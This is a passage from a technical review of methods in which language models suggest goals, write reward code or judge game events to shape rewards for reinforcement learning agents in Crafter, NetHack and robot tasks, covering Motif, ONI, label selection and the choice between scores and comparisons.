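Other researchers have used a language model to write the reward as code. In *From Laws to Motivation*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024) gave a language model records of people playing Crafter and asked it to infer what each action requires, consumes and produces. The model then wrote code that gave the agent 1 point for the first valid use of each action. In one version, the agent also lost half a point the first time it tried an action with none of its requirements met. A rule inferred from a few examples can be too strict. For example, if every recorded player happened to carry two pieces of wood when making a pickaxe, the model may infer that two are necessary.

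*Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes SGRL, a method in which a language model writes a reusable program that proposes goals and gives each a priority. The model revises the priorities every 2 million steps. The agent receives the goals as part of its input, and a mask blocks actions that do not serve them. If the goal is to mine iron, for example, the agent can move around or use its tool, but it can't go to sleep. SGRL steers the agent's choices directly instead of using a similarity reward like ELLM's.

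The mask is strictest 40% of the way through training and disappears after 80%. A permanently strict mask did about as well at 5 million steps but worse at 10 million, which suggests that following the language model helped the agent early in training but hindered it later. Removing the priorities hurt performance more than removing the mask.

The same group later trained the goal-suggesting model itself. In *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that models without such training depend on carefully designed prompts and may suggest goals that are inconsistent or do not fit the situation. They fine-tuned a model that reads images as well as text on preferences between goals, using data from one Crafter-like game. They report that their agent collected diamonds earlier and scored higher than the methods they compared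 it with. Training on game data gives up some of ELLM's original appeal, which was that a model's general knowledge would remove the need for data from each new game.

### Are the results comparable?

Most of these papers report Crafter's standard score. If sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i, the score is

exp( (1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

This formula gives a lot of weight to rare achievements, so raising one achievement's success rate from 0% to 1% helps far more than raising another's from 50% to 51%. Human experts score 50.5%. The baseline in the first three rows of the table is a learner without suggested goals. In the last row, it is an agent with rewards from the same inferred rules but no penalties. Craftax-Classic is a much faster reimplementation of Crafter.

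| Method | Game and training steps | Score | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLLM with GPT-4 | Crafter, 1 million | 26.4% | 14.5% (DreamerV3) |
| SGRL | Craftax-Classic, 5 million | 33.8% | 24.8% (PPO) |
| ELLM, rerun by Qi and colleagues | Craftax-Classic, 5 million | 28.4% | 24.8% (PPO) |
| Inferred rules with penalties | Crafter, 4 million | 12.3% | 9.7% (without penalties) |

DreamerV3 is a world-model agent that uses no language, and PPO is a standard learning algorithm. Achievement Distillation, a stronger learner without language, scored 21.8% after the same million steps, which makes DLLM's lead look smaller. Comparisons within a row are more informative than comparisons between rows, because the rows differ in learning algorithm, language model and training time. The comparison for the inferred rules shows only the effect of the penalties. Chen and colleagues also report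 0.9% for an agent rewarded only for changes in its health, but they list zero training steps for it, so that figure is weak evidence about the rules.

ELLM is an especially misleading baseline. The DLLM and SGRL papers both report a reward of 6.0 for it on Crafter, a figure Qi and colleagues say they copied from earlier work. It matches the roughly 6 achievements of the original agent, which had an older learning algorithm, 260 actions and no reward from the game. When Qi and colleagues reran ELLM on Craftax-Classic with PPO and a newer language model, its reward was 12.2. PPO alone reached 11.9, and the difference is well within the variation between runs. Most of ELLM's apparent weakness on Crafter therefore came from the rest of the system. The rerun also gives little evidence that ELLM's suggestions help an agent that already receives the game's rewards.

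SGRL's advantage is more convincing, since it collected a diamond after about 3.7 million steps and none of the compared methods did so within 5 million. But PPO processed about seven times as many steps per second, so it would get far more practice in the same computing time. DLLM's advantage was smaller in Minecraft itself, where it reached an average of 10.0 of 12 milestones after 100 million steps, compared with 9.1 for DreamerV3.

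### When suggestions do not help

Du and colleagues expect little benefit when a skill is hard to put into words. The goal "pick up the cup" doesn't specify how to move each finger, and an agent that can't yet grip anything will never earn the reward. Suggestions also add little when there are few possible goals, or when a text caption leaves out important details of the scene. The model can also miss a necessary step. Codex, for example, never suggested a wood pickaxe.

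Missing information limits even a strong model. In HomeGrid, a simulated house where each situation has a correct next goal, GPT-4's suggestions for DLLM were correct 53% of the time when the model was given only the task and what the agent could see. When it was given the location and state of every object, its suggestions were still correct only 67% of the time, though the agents improved.

Common sense can also be wrong about a particular world. A language model may have learned that a wood pickaxe in Minecraft takes three planks and two sticks, as Chen and colleagues point out, but Crafter requires one piece of wood and a nearby table. Inferring the rules from play can correct this, but only if someone has already played the game. Most of the experiments took place in households or in Minecraft and its imitations, which people have written about at length, so a game with unfamiliar rules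 would be a harder test. When Liu and colleagues checked GPT-4's goals by hand, only 0.5% defied common sense in Minecraft, compared with 11% in Crafter.

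## Turning a model's preferences over game events into a reward function

ELLM could query a language model throughout training because it stored and reused most of the answers. NetHack, a dungeon game, is far larger than Crafter, and agents train on it for billions of steps. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that uses the language model only before the agent starts training. The language model compares pairs of events from recorded games, and a small reward model learns to reproduce its preferences. The agent then trains on the reward model's output.

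### NetHack and its messages

In NetHack, a game from 1987, the player has to descend through more than 50 dungeon levels, find an amulet and escape with it. The game generates a new dungeon each time, and a player whose character dies has to start again from the top. In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) turned the game into a reinforcement learning test with 93 possible actions and defined smaller tasks, such as finding the stairs to the next level or reaching the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down.

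A winning game of NetHack can take hundreds of thousands of steps. According to *BALROG* (2024), a collection of games for testing language models, agents that learn NetHack from scratch do badly because rewards are sparse, games are very long, much depends on chance, and it is hard to tell which actions led to a success. Küttler and colleagues point out that rewarding novelty is unlikely to solve this, because almost every state in NetHack is new. In their trials, a popular novelty method helped three of four characters find the first staircase more often, but it raised the average score of one of them, the monk, only from 748 to 780. Apart from one lucky game, none of their agents found the Oracle.

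Researchers often measure progress in NetHack by the game's score, which increases as the player goes deeper, kills monsters and collects gold. Expert players can win while keeping their score low, so it does not always reflect progress towards winning. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) reports a separate measure of progress for this reason. NetHack is still used to test language-model agents, for example in *PRO-LONG* (2026).

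NetHack suits a judge that reads text because the game describes many of its own events. Short messages such as "You kill the newt!", "The door opens." and "It's solid stone." appear on 10% to 20% of screens. Motif uses them as captions, so it needs no hand-written or trained captioner. The judge receives only these messages, while the agent also observes the map and its character's health, position and other statistics.

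### Collecting the preferences

Motif starts with recorded games. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues trained agents to maximise the game's score for 1 billion steps in each of ten separate runs. They saved 100 games after every 100 million steps, so the recordings include play by both weaker and more capable agents. This gave them about 10 million observations, without the agents' actions or rewards, from which they drew 500,000 random pairs.

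The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open language model, judged the pairs. For each pair, the reward prompt gave instructions to recall relevant knowledge of NetHack, analyse the two messages, and choose the one more likely to show progress, or neither. It also included an instruction to prefer agents that raise their score, "for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs". If code could not find a choice in the answer, the system prompted the model once more and dropped the pair if that also failed. The system labelled pairs of identical messages "neither" without prompting the model.

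In one example, the judge preferred a message about a staircase and an orcish helmet to "It's solid stone.", reasoning that the player might be able to go deeper. The choice was sensible, but the reasoning was wrong because the staircase led up. In another example, the judge compared a blank message with "It's solid stone." and answered that neither showed progress.

### Fitting a reward model to the preferences

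The reward model gives each message m a score r(m). For messages A and B, the Bradley–Terry model turns the two scores into P(A ≻ B), the probability that the judge prefers A. Training reduces the *loss*, a number that is larger when the reward model's probabilities fit the judge's answers badly. The loss for one pair is

- −log P(A ≻ B), if the judge chose A;
- −log P(B ≻ A), if it chose B;
- −½ log P(A ≻ B) − ½ log P(B ≻ A), if it chose neither.

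Suppose "The door opens." has a score of 1.2 and "It's solid stone." has −0.8. The difference is 2, so the probability that the judge prefers the door is

exp(1.2) / (exp(1.2) + exp(−0.8)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.88

If the judge chose the door, the loss is 0.13, and training will slightly widen the gap between the two scores. If it chose the stone, the loss is 2.13, and training will push the scores strongly the other way. If it chose neither, the loss is 1.13, and training will pull the scores together, because the loss for that answer is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal.

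Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all pairs. The network reads each message letter by letter, so it can also score messages that weren't in any of the pairs. For example, if the judge preferred "You kill the newt!", a similar message about a jackal will probably get a high score too.

### From scores to rewards

These scores are not yet suitable as rewards. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences, so adding 10 to every score would fit the judge's answers equally well, but the agent would then earn a large reward for walking into a wall. Motif therefore subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. It then calculates the intrinsic reward as

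r_int(m) = r(m) / N(m)^β if r(m) ≥ ε, else 0

Here, N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode, β controls how quickly the reward shrinks, and ε is a threshold. The researchers set β to 3 and ε to the median score, so about half of the scores produce no reward.

Suppose the scores in the example are already normalised and the threshold is 0. The agent gets no reward for the stone message. With an exponent of 1, it gets 1.2 the first time the door message appears, then 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The total keeps growing, and an agent that opened and closed the same door until the message had appeared 100 times would collect about 6.2. With Motif's exponent of 3, the rewards are 1.2, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.02. The total stays below 1.45 however often the message appears, so repeating an event adds little reward.

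This division was essential to Motif. Without it, agents got stuck in endless loops, seeking out armour and weapons that the judge preferred but that they couldn't use with their limited set of actions. The division also limits the harm from the judge's mistakes. For no obvious reason, "It's a wall." is among the most highly rewarded messages, but it can't earn the agent much more than one full reward per game.

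The threshold removes some of the noise from an imperfect judge, but it also discards information. Messages about kicking the player's kitten and attacking a peaceful character are among the lowest-scoring. After thresholding, they earn zero, the same as a dull message, so the agent isn't punished for those actions.

Finally, the agent trains on a weighted sum of the intrinsic and extrinsic rewards:

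r = α₁ r_int + α₂ r_ext

Setting α₂ to zero leaves the agent with only the judge's preferences.

### How well the agents played

Agents trained only on Motif's intrinsic reward achieved higher game scores than agents trained on the score itself. Combining the two rewards worked better still. Each result was an average over ten training runs.

Training on Motif's reward alone raised the score more than training on the score itself. The agents that trained on the score rushed down the stairs for quick points and met dangerous monsters before their characters were strong enough to fight them. Motif's agents killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Agents trained on both rewards used these fighting skills to go deeper and collect more gold, although they died sooner than those trained on Motif's reward alone. The score also gives an agent points for killing its own pet.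 Agents trained on the score killed their pets in 99% of games, compared with 33% for Motif's agents, though the 33% figure varied widely between runs.

However, the intrinsic reward was not independent of the score. The prompt listed three things that increase the score, and the recorded games came from agents trained on the score. When the researchers removed these hints from the prompt, the agents still performed well, though not as well as before, which suggests that much of the benefit came from Llama 2's prior knowledge of NetHack.

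The other tasks gave the agent a single reward for reaching a particular place. In the easiest, finding the way to the second level, Motif learned faster than the novelty method but ended up slightly less successful. In the third- and fourth-level tasks, agents trained with only the task's reward never succeeded, and neither did those using the main novelty method. Motif's agents made substantial progress with only the intrinsic reward, and more when they also received the task's reward. Some other comparison methods also made gains on the fourth-level task, but only when they received the task's reward as well.

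On the Oracle task, Motif's agents succeeded about 30% of the time with both rewards, but this figure is misleading because they mostly made another monster look like the Oracle instead of reaching the real one. The staircase tasks are better evidence that the method helps agents explore.

Another version gave every message a reward of 1. It was not competitive with Motif, so the gains did not come simply from rewarding agents for making the game print messages.

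A cruder way of choosing which messages to reward can also work. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, reran Motif alongside a simplified version of ELLM, which rewarded each message according to how similar its wording was to a written goal and divided the reward by the same power of N(m). The simplified ELLM's results were close to Motif's on the score, staircase and Oracle tasks. Without the division, its success rate was zero on the three tasks in that test.

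This weakens the case that Motif needs a language model's understanding of the game, at least in these tasks. But word similarity could not handle more complicated goals. When Zheng and colleagues told one agent using their simplified ELLM to collect gold without fighting and another to fight without collecting gold, the two behaved almost identically. The tasks are also all set in the opening levels of NetHack, where agents see only a small fraction of the game's messages. A better understanding of the game might matter more in deeper levels.

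The preference method has also worked outside NetHack. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues tested it on NetHack, web tasks, the word game Wordle and simulated robot arms in their 2024 comparison of reward methods. Agents averaged 89.9 with rewards from a model's preferences and 86.3 with human-designed rewards. The researchers do not claim that the model's rewards are better in general, since people can always put more knowledge into a reward. For the robot tasks, they first trained the judging model on captioned images from the task.

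### Rewarding progress before it pays off

Suppose an agent opens a door on step 40 and finds a staircase behind it on step 140. If only the staircase earns a reward, credit assignment has to span 100 steps. A novelty reward shortens the delay because the agent receives it on entering the new room. Motif shortens the delay further by rewarding the agent as soon as the door opens.

Many of the highest-scoring messages in Motif describe events that make later progress possible, such as opening a door, finding a hidden passage or moving a boulder out of the way. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues call the resulting reward *anticipatory* and think this is a large part of why Motif works. The language model can prefer an open door without seeing what happens next because its training text contains many examples of why people open doors.

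They compare this reward to a *value function*, which gives the return an agent can expect from a state s if it follows policy π from there:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | starting from s ]

A state next to the stairs can have a high value even if it earns no reward. An agent with an accurate value function could choose well by looking only one step ahead, because the value of the next state would already account for later rewards. Agents normally have to learn their value function from experience, which is slow when rewards are sparse. If the judge's preferences already resemble an accurate value function, the agent has less to learn.

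The 2024 comparison provides some evidence that they do. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues measured how well the value functions of agents at different stages of training correlated with rewards derived from a model's preferences. In three kinds of environment, the correlation increased as the agents improved, and it was higher than the correlation with the environment's own reward. For Wordle, the researchers coded a near-optimal player and estimated its value function by averaging the results of many games. This value function correlated almost perfectly with the preference-derived rewards. In the key-and-door grid world, an agent trained on such rewards needed only a fraction of the steps required by one trained on the environment's sparse reward.

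The Wordle result depends on the judge using the correct rules. When the researchers changed what the game's colours meant, the correlation became very poor, and it recovered when they added hints about the new rules to the prompt. A judge that applies familiar rules to an unfamiliar game may therefore reward the agent for moving away from its goal.

The same paper connects these rewards to a method that uses a rough estimate of value, h, to simplify the agent's problem. The agent trains on the reward

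r̃ = r + (1 − λ) γ E[h(s′)]

and its discount factor falls from γ to λγ. Here, s′ is the next state, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how far the agent relies on its own experience. With λ = 1, this is the original problem. With λ = 0, the agent looks only one step ahead and trusts h for everything after that. If γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the new discount factor is 0.891, and the agent effectively looks about 9 steps ahead instead of 100. This makes learning easier, but if h is wrong, the agent may settle on a worse policy.

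Motif adds the judge's reward without shortening the agent's horizon in this way. The agent could collect this reward repeatedly by returning to promising situations if Motif did not divide it by the number of repeats. The formula is best read as an explanation of why a value-like reward can help and what happens when that reward is inaccurate.

The evidence for this account is still indirect. A correlation between rewards and values doesn't show that anticipation caused the gains in NetHack. Simple word matching also succeeded, so the agents may mainly have needed rewards for producing a variety of relevant events, in which case a rough list of those events would have been enough. A more direct test would remove the rewards for doors, passages and boulders, keep those for kills and gold, and measure how much worse the agents played.

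### What Motif needs before training

Motif's reward model needs recordings of a wide range of events. In the NetHack experiments, these came from agents that had trained on the score, even when the new task was to reach a staircase. Zheng and colleagues count this as a billion extra steps of play, which is the length of just one of the ten runs. They also point out that agents usually need a reward they can learn from before they play well enough to produce varied recordings, and the lack of such a reward is the problem Motif is meant to solve.

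The comparison on the staircase tasks is harder to interpret because the agents that never succeeded had only a sparse reward, whereas Motif's reward model had learned from games played by agents with a dense one. The results show that Motif can turn those games into useful guidance, but not that it would work in a game with no existing dense reward.

The recordings do not have to come from strong players. Removing all pairs involving games that scored above 700 reduced performance only slightly, as did removing the highest- and lowest-scoring quarters of games. Both changes left about 100,000 pairs. Performance collapsed only with a few tens of thousands of pairs. Motif's agents also sometimes doubled the scores of the agents that had supplied the recordings. Because the reward model needs only observations, videos of people playing could be another source, although these experiments did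 not test that.

Labelling the pairs can take several days of GPU time, and the three stages have to run one after another. A designer who wants a different reward can reuse the recordings but has to label them again and train a new reward model. Zheng and colleagues later found that a model with 8 billion parameters labelled the pairs about as usefully as one with 70 billion, which would reduce the GPU time needed.

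Motif also depends on NetHack printing descriptions of its events, which many environments do not do, and on being able to count repeats, which is harder when no two observations are exactly alike, as with a robot's camera.

Motif's reward model also stays fixed, so the agent can reach situations that the labels don't cover. According to the theory behind the value estimate h, h can become "stale" in the same way unless the designer updates it on on-policy data.

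Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues tried to do without the count of repeats. They showed the judge pairs of short sequences instead of single observations and asked it to avoid repetitive ones. Agents explored NetHack about as well as they had with the count, as long as the reward took earlier observations into account and the judge labelled new experience during training. When the researchers collected all the labels in advance, the agents' performance collapsed.

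## Labelling the agent's experience while it learns

Motif cannot start until someone has recorded games for the judge to label. If the judge labels the agent's own experience during training, nobody has to collect recordings first, and the labels cover the agent's current behaviour. In NetHack, however, the judge is too slow to label every step. Zheng and colleagues trained agents for 2 billion steps in 19 to 20 hours, or about 28,000 steps per second. In that time, a server running the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on one GPU labelled about 810,000 captions, or about 12 per second, which is 0.04% of the steps. At that rate, labelling every step would take more than five years.

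Chu and colleagues could have a judge label every fourth step because their training runs were short. In NetHack, even if faster hardware made the judge a hundred times faster, it would cover only 4% of the steps. The designer therefore has to decide which experience to label and how to reward the agent for the rest.

### How ONI labels captions during play

Zheng and colleagues' system, ONI, runs 480 copies of NetHack on one machine and the language model on another. The two run asynchronously, so the game never waits for a label. When the agent meets a caption that has no label, ONI puts it in a queue. The language model takes the newest caption first and labels it 1 if it is helpful for making progress, or 0 if it isn't. ONI stores the label in a table and uses it from then on.

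Suppose the agent sees "You find a hidden passage" for the first time. The table has no entry for this caption, so the agent earns no intrinsic reward, and the caption joins the queue. If the judge labels it helpful, the agent earns a reward the next time the message appears in any of the 480 games. As in Motif, ONI divides the reward by the cube of N(c), the number of times caption c has appeared in that game:

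r_int(c) = H(c) / N(c)³ if c is in the table, else 0

Here, H(c) is the stored label. This version is called ONI-retrieval because it only looks up stored labels. The prompt reserves the helpful label for "extremely helpful" messages, so neutral and harmful events both receive a reward of zero. Events the judge hasn't labelled yet also receive zero, and the agent cannot tell these cases apart.

The judge labels the newest caption first, so it labels experience from the current policy. Older captions move down the queue and may never get a label unless the agent encounters them again. Zheng and colleagues chose this order for simplicity.

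ONI-retrieval treats "You kill the newt!" and "You kill the jackal!" as unrelated. ONI-classification adds a reward model that, like Motif's, can also score messages the judge hasn't labelled. It estimates p(c), the probability that the judge would call the caption helpful. The reward becomes

r_int(c) = 1 / N(c)³ if p(c) > 0.5, else 0

The reward model trains alongside the agent, so the reward changes as the agent learns. To stop the reward model from memorising the first few labels, ONI gives it only a few updates per batch until 25,000 labels have arrived, which takes about 36 minutes at the average rate. A third version, ONI-ranking, learns from comparisons, as Motif does.

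The judge, table and classification model slow training only slightly, from about 32,000 steps per second to 30,000 with the judge and table and 26,000 with all three.

For speed, too, Zheng and colleagues used a simplified ELLM as a baseline, which adds up ready-made embeddings of the caption's words. When they tried sentence embeddings, as in the original ELLM, the speed fell from 28,000 steps per second to 1,400, even with the embeddings cached. At that speed, 2 billion steps would take more than 16 days.

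### Matching Motif without its recordings

Over five training runs per method, ONI-classification matched Motif on the score task and on reaching the third- and fourth-level staircases. ONI-retrieval did almost as well, and ONI-ranking brought no significant gain. Among agents trained on the intrinsic reward alone, ONI-classification beat Motif on three of four measures, which were experience level, depth, gold and the number of places explored.

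ONI did well on the Oracle task, but not as well as Motif. The gap is hard to interpret because Motif's agents mostly succeeded by making another monster look like the Oracle rather than by finding it. ONI's lower success rate could mean that its agents explored less well, or that they discovered this trick less often.

ONI's main practical advantage is that it needs no earlier play with a dense reward, but it still relies on some knowledge of the score. Its prompt keeps Motif's hints about what raises the score and adds four labelled examples. A designer working on an unfamiliar game would have to write such a prompt without knowing which events matter.

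### How many labels does the agent need?

Zheng and colleagues gave the language model four GPUs instead of one and compared agents on the score and Oracle tasks. The larger server labelled many more captions, which they describe as a doubling, but the agents did no better. They also tested randomly discarding 90% or 99% of the labels. With 1% left, ONI-retrieval's performance collapsed, while ONI-classification did about as well as before. At the usual labelling rate, 1% would be about 8,000 labels for 2 billion steps.

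These results make sense if most labels are redundant for a network that can generalise. After training on a few dozen messages about killing monsters, the reward model gains little from another. A table, however, needs a label for each message. This difference hardly mattered with the full set of labels, because the opening levels of NetHack repeat a fairly small set of useful messages. Zheng and colleagues expect a larger gap between the two versions where captions are more varied.

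The test with 1% of labels only simulates a reduction in computing, since the language model had already produced the labels that the researchers discarded. But it suggests that a designer could use a much smaller server, or use the same computing time to run a slower and better language model.

*MemReward* (2026) found similar redundancy in the training of language models. Its system connects related questions, chains of reasoning and answers in a graph, then uses a few labelled attempts to predict rewards for the others. Across 13 tests of mathematics, question answering and programming, models trained with correct labels for only 20% of attempts did nearly as well as models trained with labels for all of them.

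### Choosing which experience to label

Dropping repeated captions can reduce redundant labelling, but ONI-ranking failed to learn when Zheng and colleagues tried it. It had been drawing pairs from every caption the agent saw, including repeats. Without repeats, the list stopped growing at about 70,000 captions, and the blank message appeared in the judge's pairs no more often than any other. The researchers think the reward model could then no longer estimate the blank message's score reliably. The agent sees that message on most steps, so an error in its score affects almost the whole game.

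They suggest choosing captions by the reward model's uncertainty instead. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, explain why uncertainty alone can waste labels. They start with a fixed set of recorded steps that have no rewards, buy correct rewards for a few of them, and train a reward model to fill in the rest. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that with high probability

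shortfall ≤ A + (2α / (1 − γ)) √E[σ²]

The shortfall is the gap between the trained policy's return and the best possible return. A depends only on the recordings, which labelling can't change. σ is the reward model's uncertainty about a state and action, and α converts it into a possible error. E averages over only the states and actions that the best policy would visit, so in a maze, reducing uncertainty about a corner that no good route passes through doesn't improve this bound.

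Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so their method, SURE, estimates which states matter from the current one. It gives each unlabelled step the score

ρ · σ² / (1 + σ²)

where ρ is higher if the agent can go on from that step to states that currently look valuable. SURE buys a label for the highest-scoring step, updates the reward model and policy, and repeats. The table gives the percentage of recorded states that needed labels before the agent reached 95% of the return it would get with every reward. HalfCheetah is a simulated running robot.

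| Task | SURE | Uncertainty only | Reachability only | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 1.96% | 1.46% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.79% | 2.51% | 2.88% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.71% | 2.49% | 4.10% | 7.06% |

In the large maze, choosing states by uncertainty barely beat choosing them at random. On a fourth task, with two rooms, SURE needed labels for 3.17% of 15,000 recorded steps, or roughly 500 labels. In the large maze it needed only 0.15%, but that was roughly 6,000 labels, because there were 4 million steps. A small percentage may just reflect a large dataset, and the same caution applies to ONI's 0.04%.

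SURE also has to retrain between labels, which makes sense when each label requires a laboratory test or a human expert. ONI's judge produces a label in less than a tenth of a second, so elaborate selection might take more time than it saves. SURE's labels were also always correct, whereas a language model's can be wrong. In *Preference VLM* (2025), a model that reads images and text judged a robot's behaviour, and the system filtered the resulting labels using its own reward model. The reward model had learned from the judge's mistakes, so the filter amplified them. With some human labels to adapt the judge, the system matched or outperformed the alternatives while using up to 50% fewer human labels.

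Uncertainty works better for deciding when to replace a fast judge with a slower, stronger one. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a fast reward model to compare chatbot answers and sent the pairs least like its training data to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. On RewardBench, a test of such comparisons, the reward model alone was right 87.3% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 alone 92.3%. Sending 42.5% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 gave 91.6%, compared with 89.1% when the researchers chose the same number at random.

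The selected pairs were harder and took DeepSeek-R1 longer to judge, so counting calls overstates the saving. The whole test took 609 seconds with selection, 541 with random choice and 1,113 with DeepSeek-R1 judging every pair. Selection still beat random choice when given about the same time, reaching 90.6% in 540 seconds with fewer calls. The trained chatbots improved only slightly. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, they won 29.8% of comparisons after training with 18.3% of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1, and 28.1% after training with none sent.

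Xu and colleagues took their pairs from the chatbot's current answers, so every label affected something the policy was doing at that moment. SURE had to search through old recordings, many of them irrelevant. This difference probably explains why uncertainty was a better guide for Xu and colleagues, and suggests uncertainty could also help ONI, whose captions come from the current policy.

Most of a robot's early attempts fail so obviously that a judge model adds nothing. VLMeg, the system in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), queries GPT-5.5 at most once per attempt. A video model first generates a clip of the robot completing the task from its starting position. A small network then compares each camera image from the attempt with the end of the clip. If no image is similar enough, the attempt gets no success reward and GPT-5.5 is not queried. Otherwise,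 GPT-5.5 receives the most similar image and decides whether the robot succeeded.

On three simulated tasks, this filter needed fewer calls than sending GPT-5.5 the last image of every attempt, and it led to more accurate judgements and robots that succeeded more often. Training with VLMeg still took 6.6 hours for 300,000 steps, including 3.1 hours generating videos, while two methods with their own trained reward models took 5.2 and 5.5 hours. The filter can also discard a success that looks unlike the generated clip. But making fewer calls makes it more practical to use a stronger judge. On these tasks, GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1 led to much better robots than an open model with 8 billion parameters, although a model of that size had been good enough to judge NetHack's short messages.

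A designer also has to check the judge on the kind of experience it will label. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports an experiment with LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, in which the judge was supposed to favour landings on the left. Before the agent began training, the judge chose the left landing in 98% of left-versus-right pairs. But an untrained agent mostly crashes, and the descriptions omitted the craft's speed and whether its legs had touched the ground, so the judge couldn't distinguish a near-landing from a high-speed impact. Even with revised descriptions, the agents did not reach the researchers' target of an 80% landing rate. Each run of a million steps cost about $5, and at that rate, judging 2 billion steps of NetHack would cost about $10,000.

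### Reusing answers and replacing the judge

ONI's table also works as a cache. The judge labels each caption once, and ONI reuses that label whenever the caption recurs. Since the judge's only input is the caption, a new label would be based on the same information as the stored one. But ONI never relabels a caption, so if the judge wrongly approves a common one, the error stays in the table for the rest of the run.

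Caching is harder when the right answer depends on what happened earlier. *TVCACHE* (2026) describes a cache for language-model agents that use tools such as databases and command lines. It stores the tools' results rather than a judge's labels, and reuses a result only if the agent's earlier tool calls guarantee that the system is in the same state as when the result was stored. Up to 70% of calls could reuse a result, and the median time per call fell by a factor of up to 6.9 without reducing the agents' rewards. A judge that reads whole trajectories would be able to reuse far fewer labels, because two long runs are rarely identical.

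An agent can reuse guidance even when situations don't repeat exactly. *MIRA* (2026) describes an agent that stores a language model's advice in a memory graph. In a key-and-door grid world, the agent noticeably outperformed PPO using only advice collected before training. With 10 or 20 more queries during training, it learned faster per step but had to wait for the answers.

A designer can also replace the judge with ordinary programs. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) describes a method in which a language model writes 80 programs that compare texts. The researchers used these programs to relabel 20,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had already judged, then trained reward models on each set of labels. The programs' labels cost about 50 times less in model fees. Reward models trained on them were about as accurate on the original kinds of comparison as those trained on GPT-4's labels, and scored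 about 4 points higher on RewardBench. The saving would be smaller against a cheap recent model, because GPT-4 was an expensive judge. The programs judged written answers, which code can read directly. To judge a robot's camera images, a designer would first have to turn the scene into text or numbers, which may require another model.

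## Comparisons or scores: which form of judgement to ask for

In two versions of ONI, the judge labels one caption at a time as helpful or not, while in ONI-ranking it picks the better of two. The form of judgement affects how much effort labelling takes, which mistakes reach the agent, and how much processing the answers need before they can serve as a reward.

### What each answer provides

A score can be used directly as a reward. In their 2024 comparison of reward methods, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues gave the judge one observation, asked for a number from 0 to 5, with higher numbers for more progress, and used that number as the agent's reward. But the judge scores each observation in a separate call, without access to its earlier scores, so it may give one event a 3 and a slightly better event a 2, even though it would have ranked them correctly side by side.

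A judge doesn't need a scale to compare two messages, but the designer has to fit a reward model to its answers. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, since n messages make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. That is 4,950 pairs for 100 messages and about 2.4 billion for 70,000. Motif's judge labelled only 500,000 pairs, and the reward model had to generalise from those to the rest.

The fitted scores also give little information about how much better one event is than another. If the judge always prefers 300 gold pieces to 3, and always prefers 4 to 3, the labels are the same for both pairs.

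### The free zero point

Motif had to normalise its scores because comparisons leave the zero point of the reward undefined. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding a constant c to every score gives

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A) + c) / (exp(r(A) + c) + exp(r(B) + c))

Since exp(r + c) = exp(c) · exp(r), the factor exp(c) appears in every term and cancels. The probabilities stay the same, so no number of comparisons can determine c.

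The agent, however, adds up its rewards. Over an episode of T steps, the constant changes the return by

c(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) = c(1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

or simply cT without discounting. If every episode has the same length, every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best policy stays the best. If episodes vary in length, the constant can change which behaviour pays. Here are three invented runs in a dungeon, without discounting:

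| Run | Steps | Original return | 0.1 added per step | 0.1 subtracted per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the stairs | 20 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Wanders, then finds the stairs | 100 | 4 | 14 | −6 |
| Dies almost at once | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The agent scores highest by wandering when the constant is positive, and scores higher by dying at once than by succeeding slowly when it is negative. All three columns fit the judge's comparisons equally well.

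The designer therefore has to choose which score counts as zero. In Motif, this could be done before training because the labels were already complete. In ONI-ranking, new labels keep arriving, so Zheng and colleagues used a running average of the scores and rewarded only scores above it. The average can rise as the agent's experience improves, so an event that used to earn a reward may stop earning one.

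A judge scoring steps from 0 to 5 may not give uneventful steps a 0. If it gives them a 2, the agent earns a reward of 2 for every step it stays alive. A yes or no question is safer here, because the judge will normally answer no for an uneventful step and the agent will earn nothing.

The zero point stops mattering when each attempt gets a single reward and the learning algorithm only compares attempts with one another. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm widely used to train language models, takes several attempts at the same request and converts each reward rᵢ into

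Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. A constant added to every reward also raises μ, so it cancels.

### Four kinds of task

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues compared scores, preferences, code and embeddings in four domains. They used five of the harder tasks from MiniWob, a set of small web pages, including ticking checkboxes and playing noughts and crosses. They also used Wordle, NetHack, and three MetaWorld tasks, such as opening a drawer with a simulated robot arm. The agents received no reward from the environment, and each result was an average over ten training runs.

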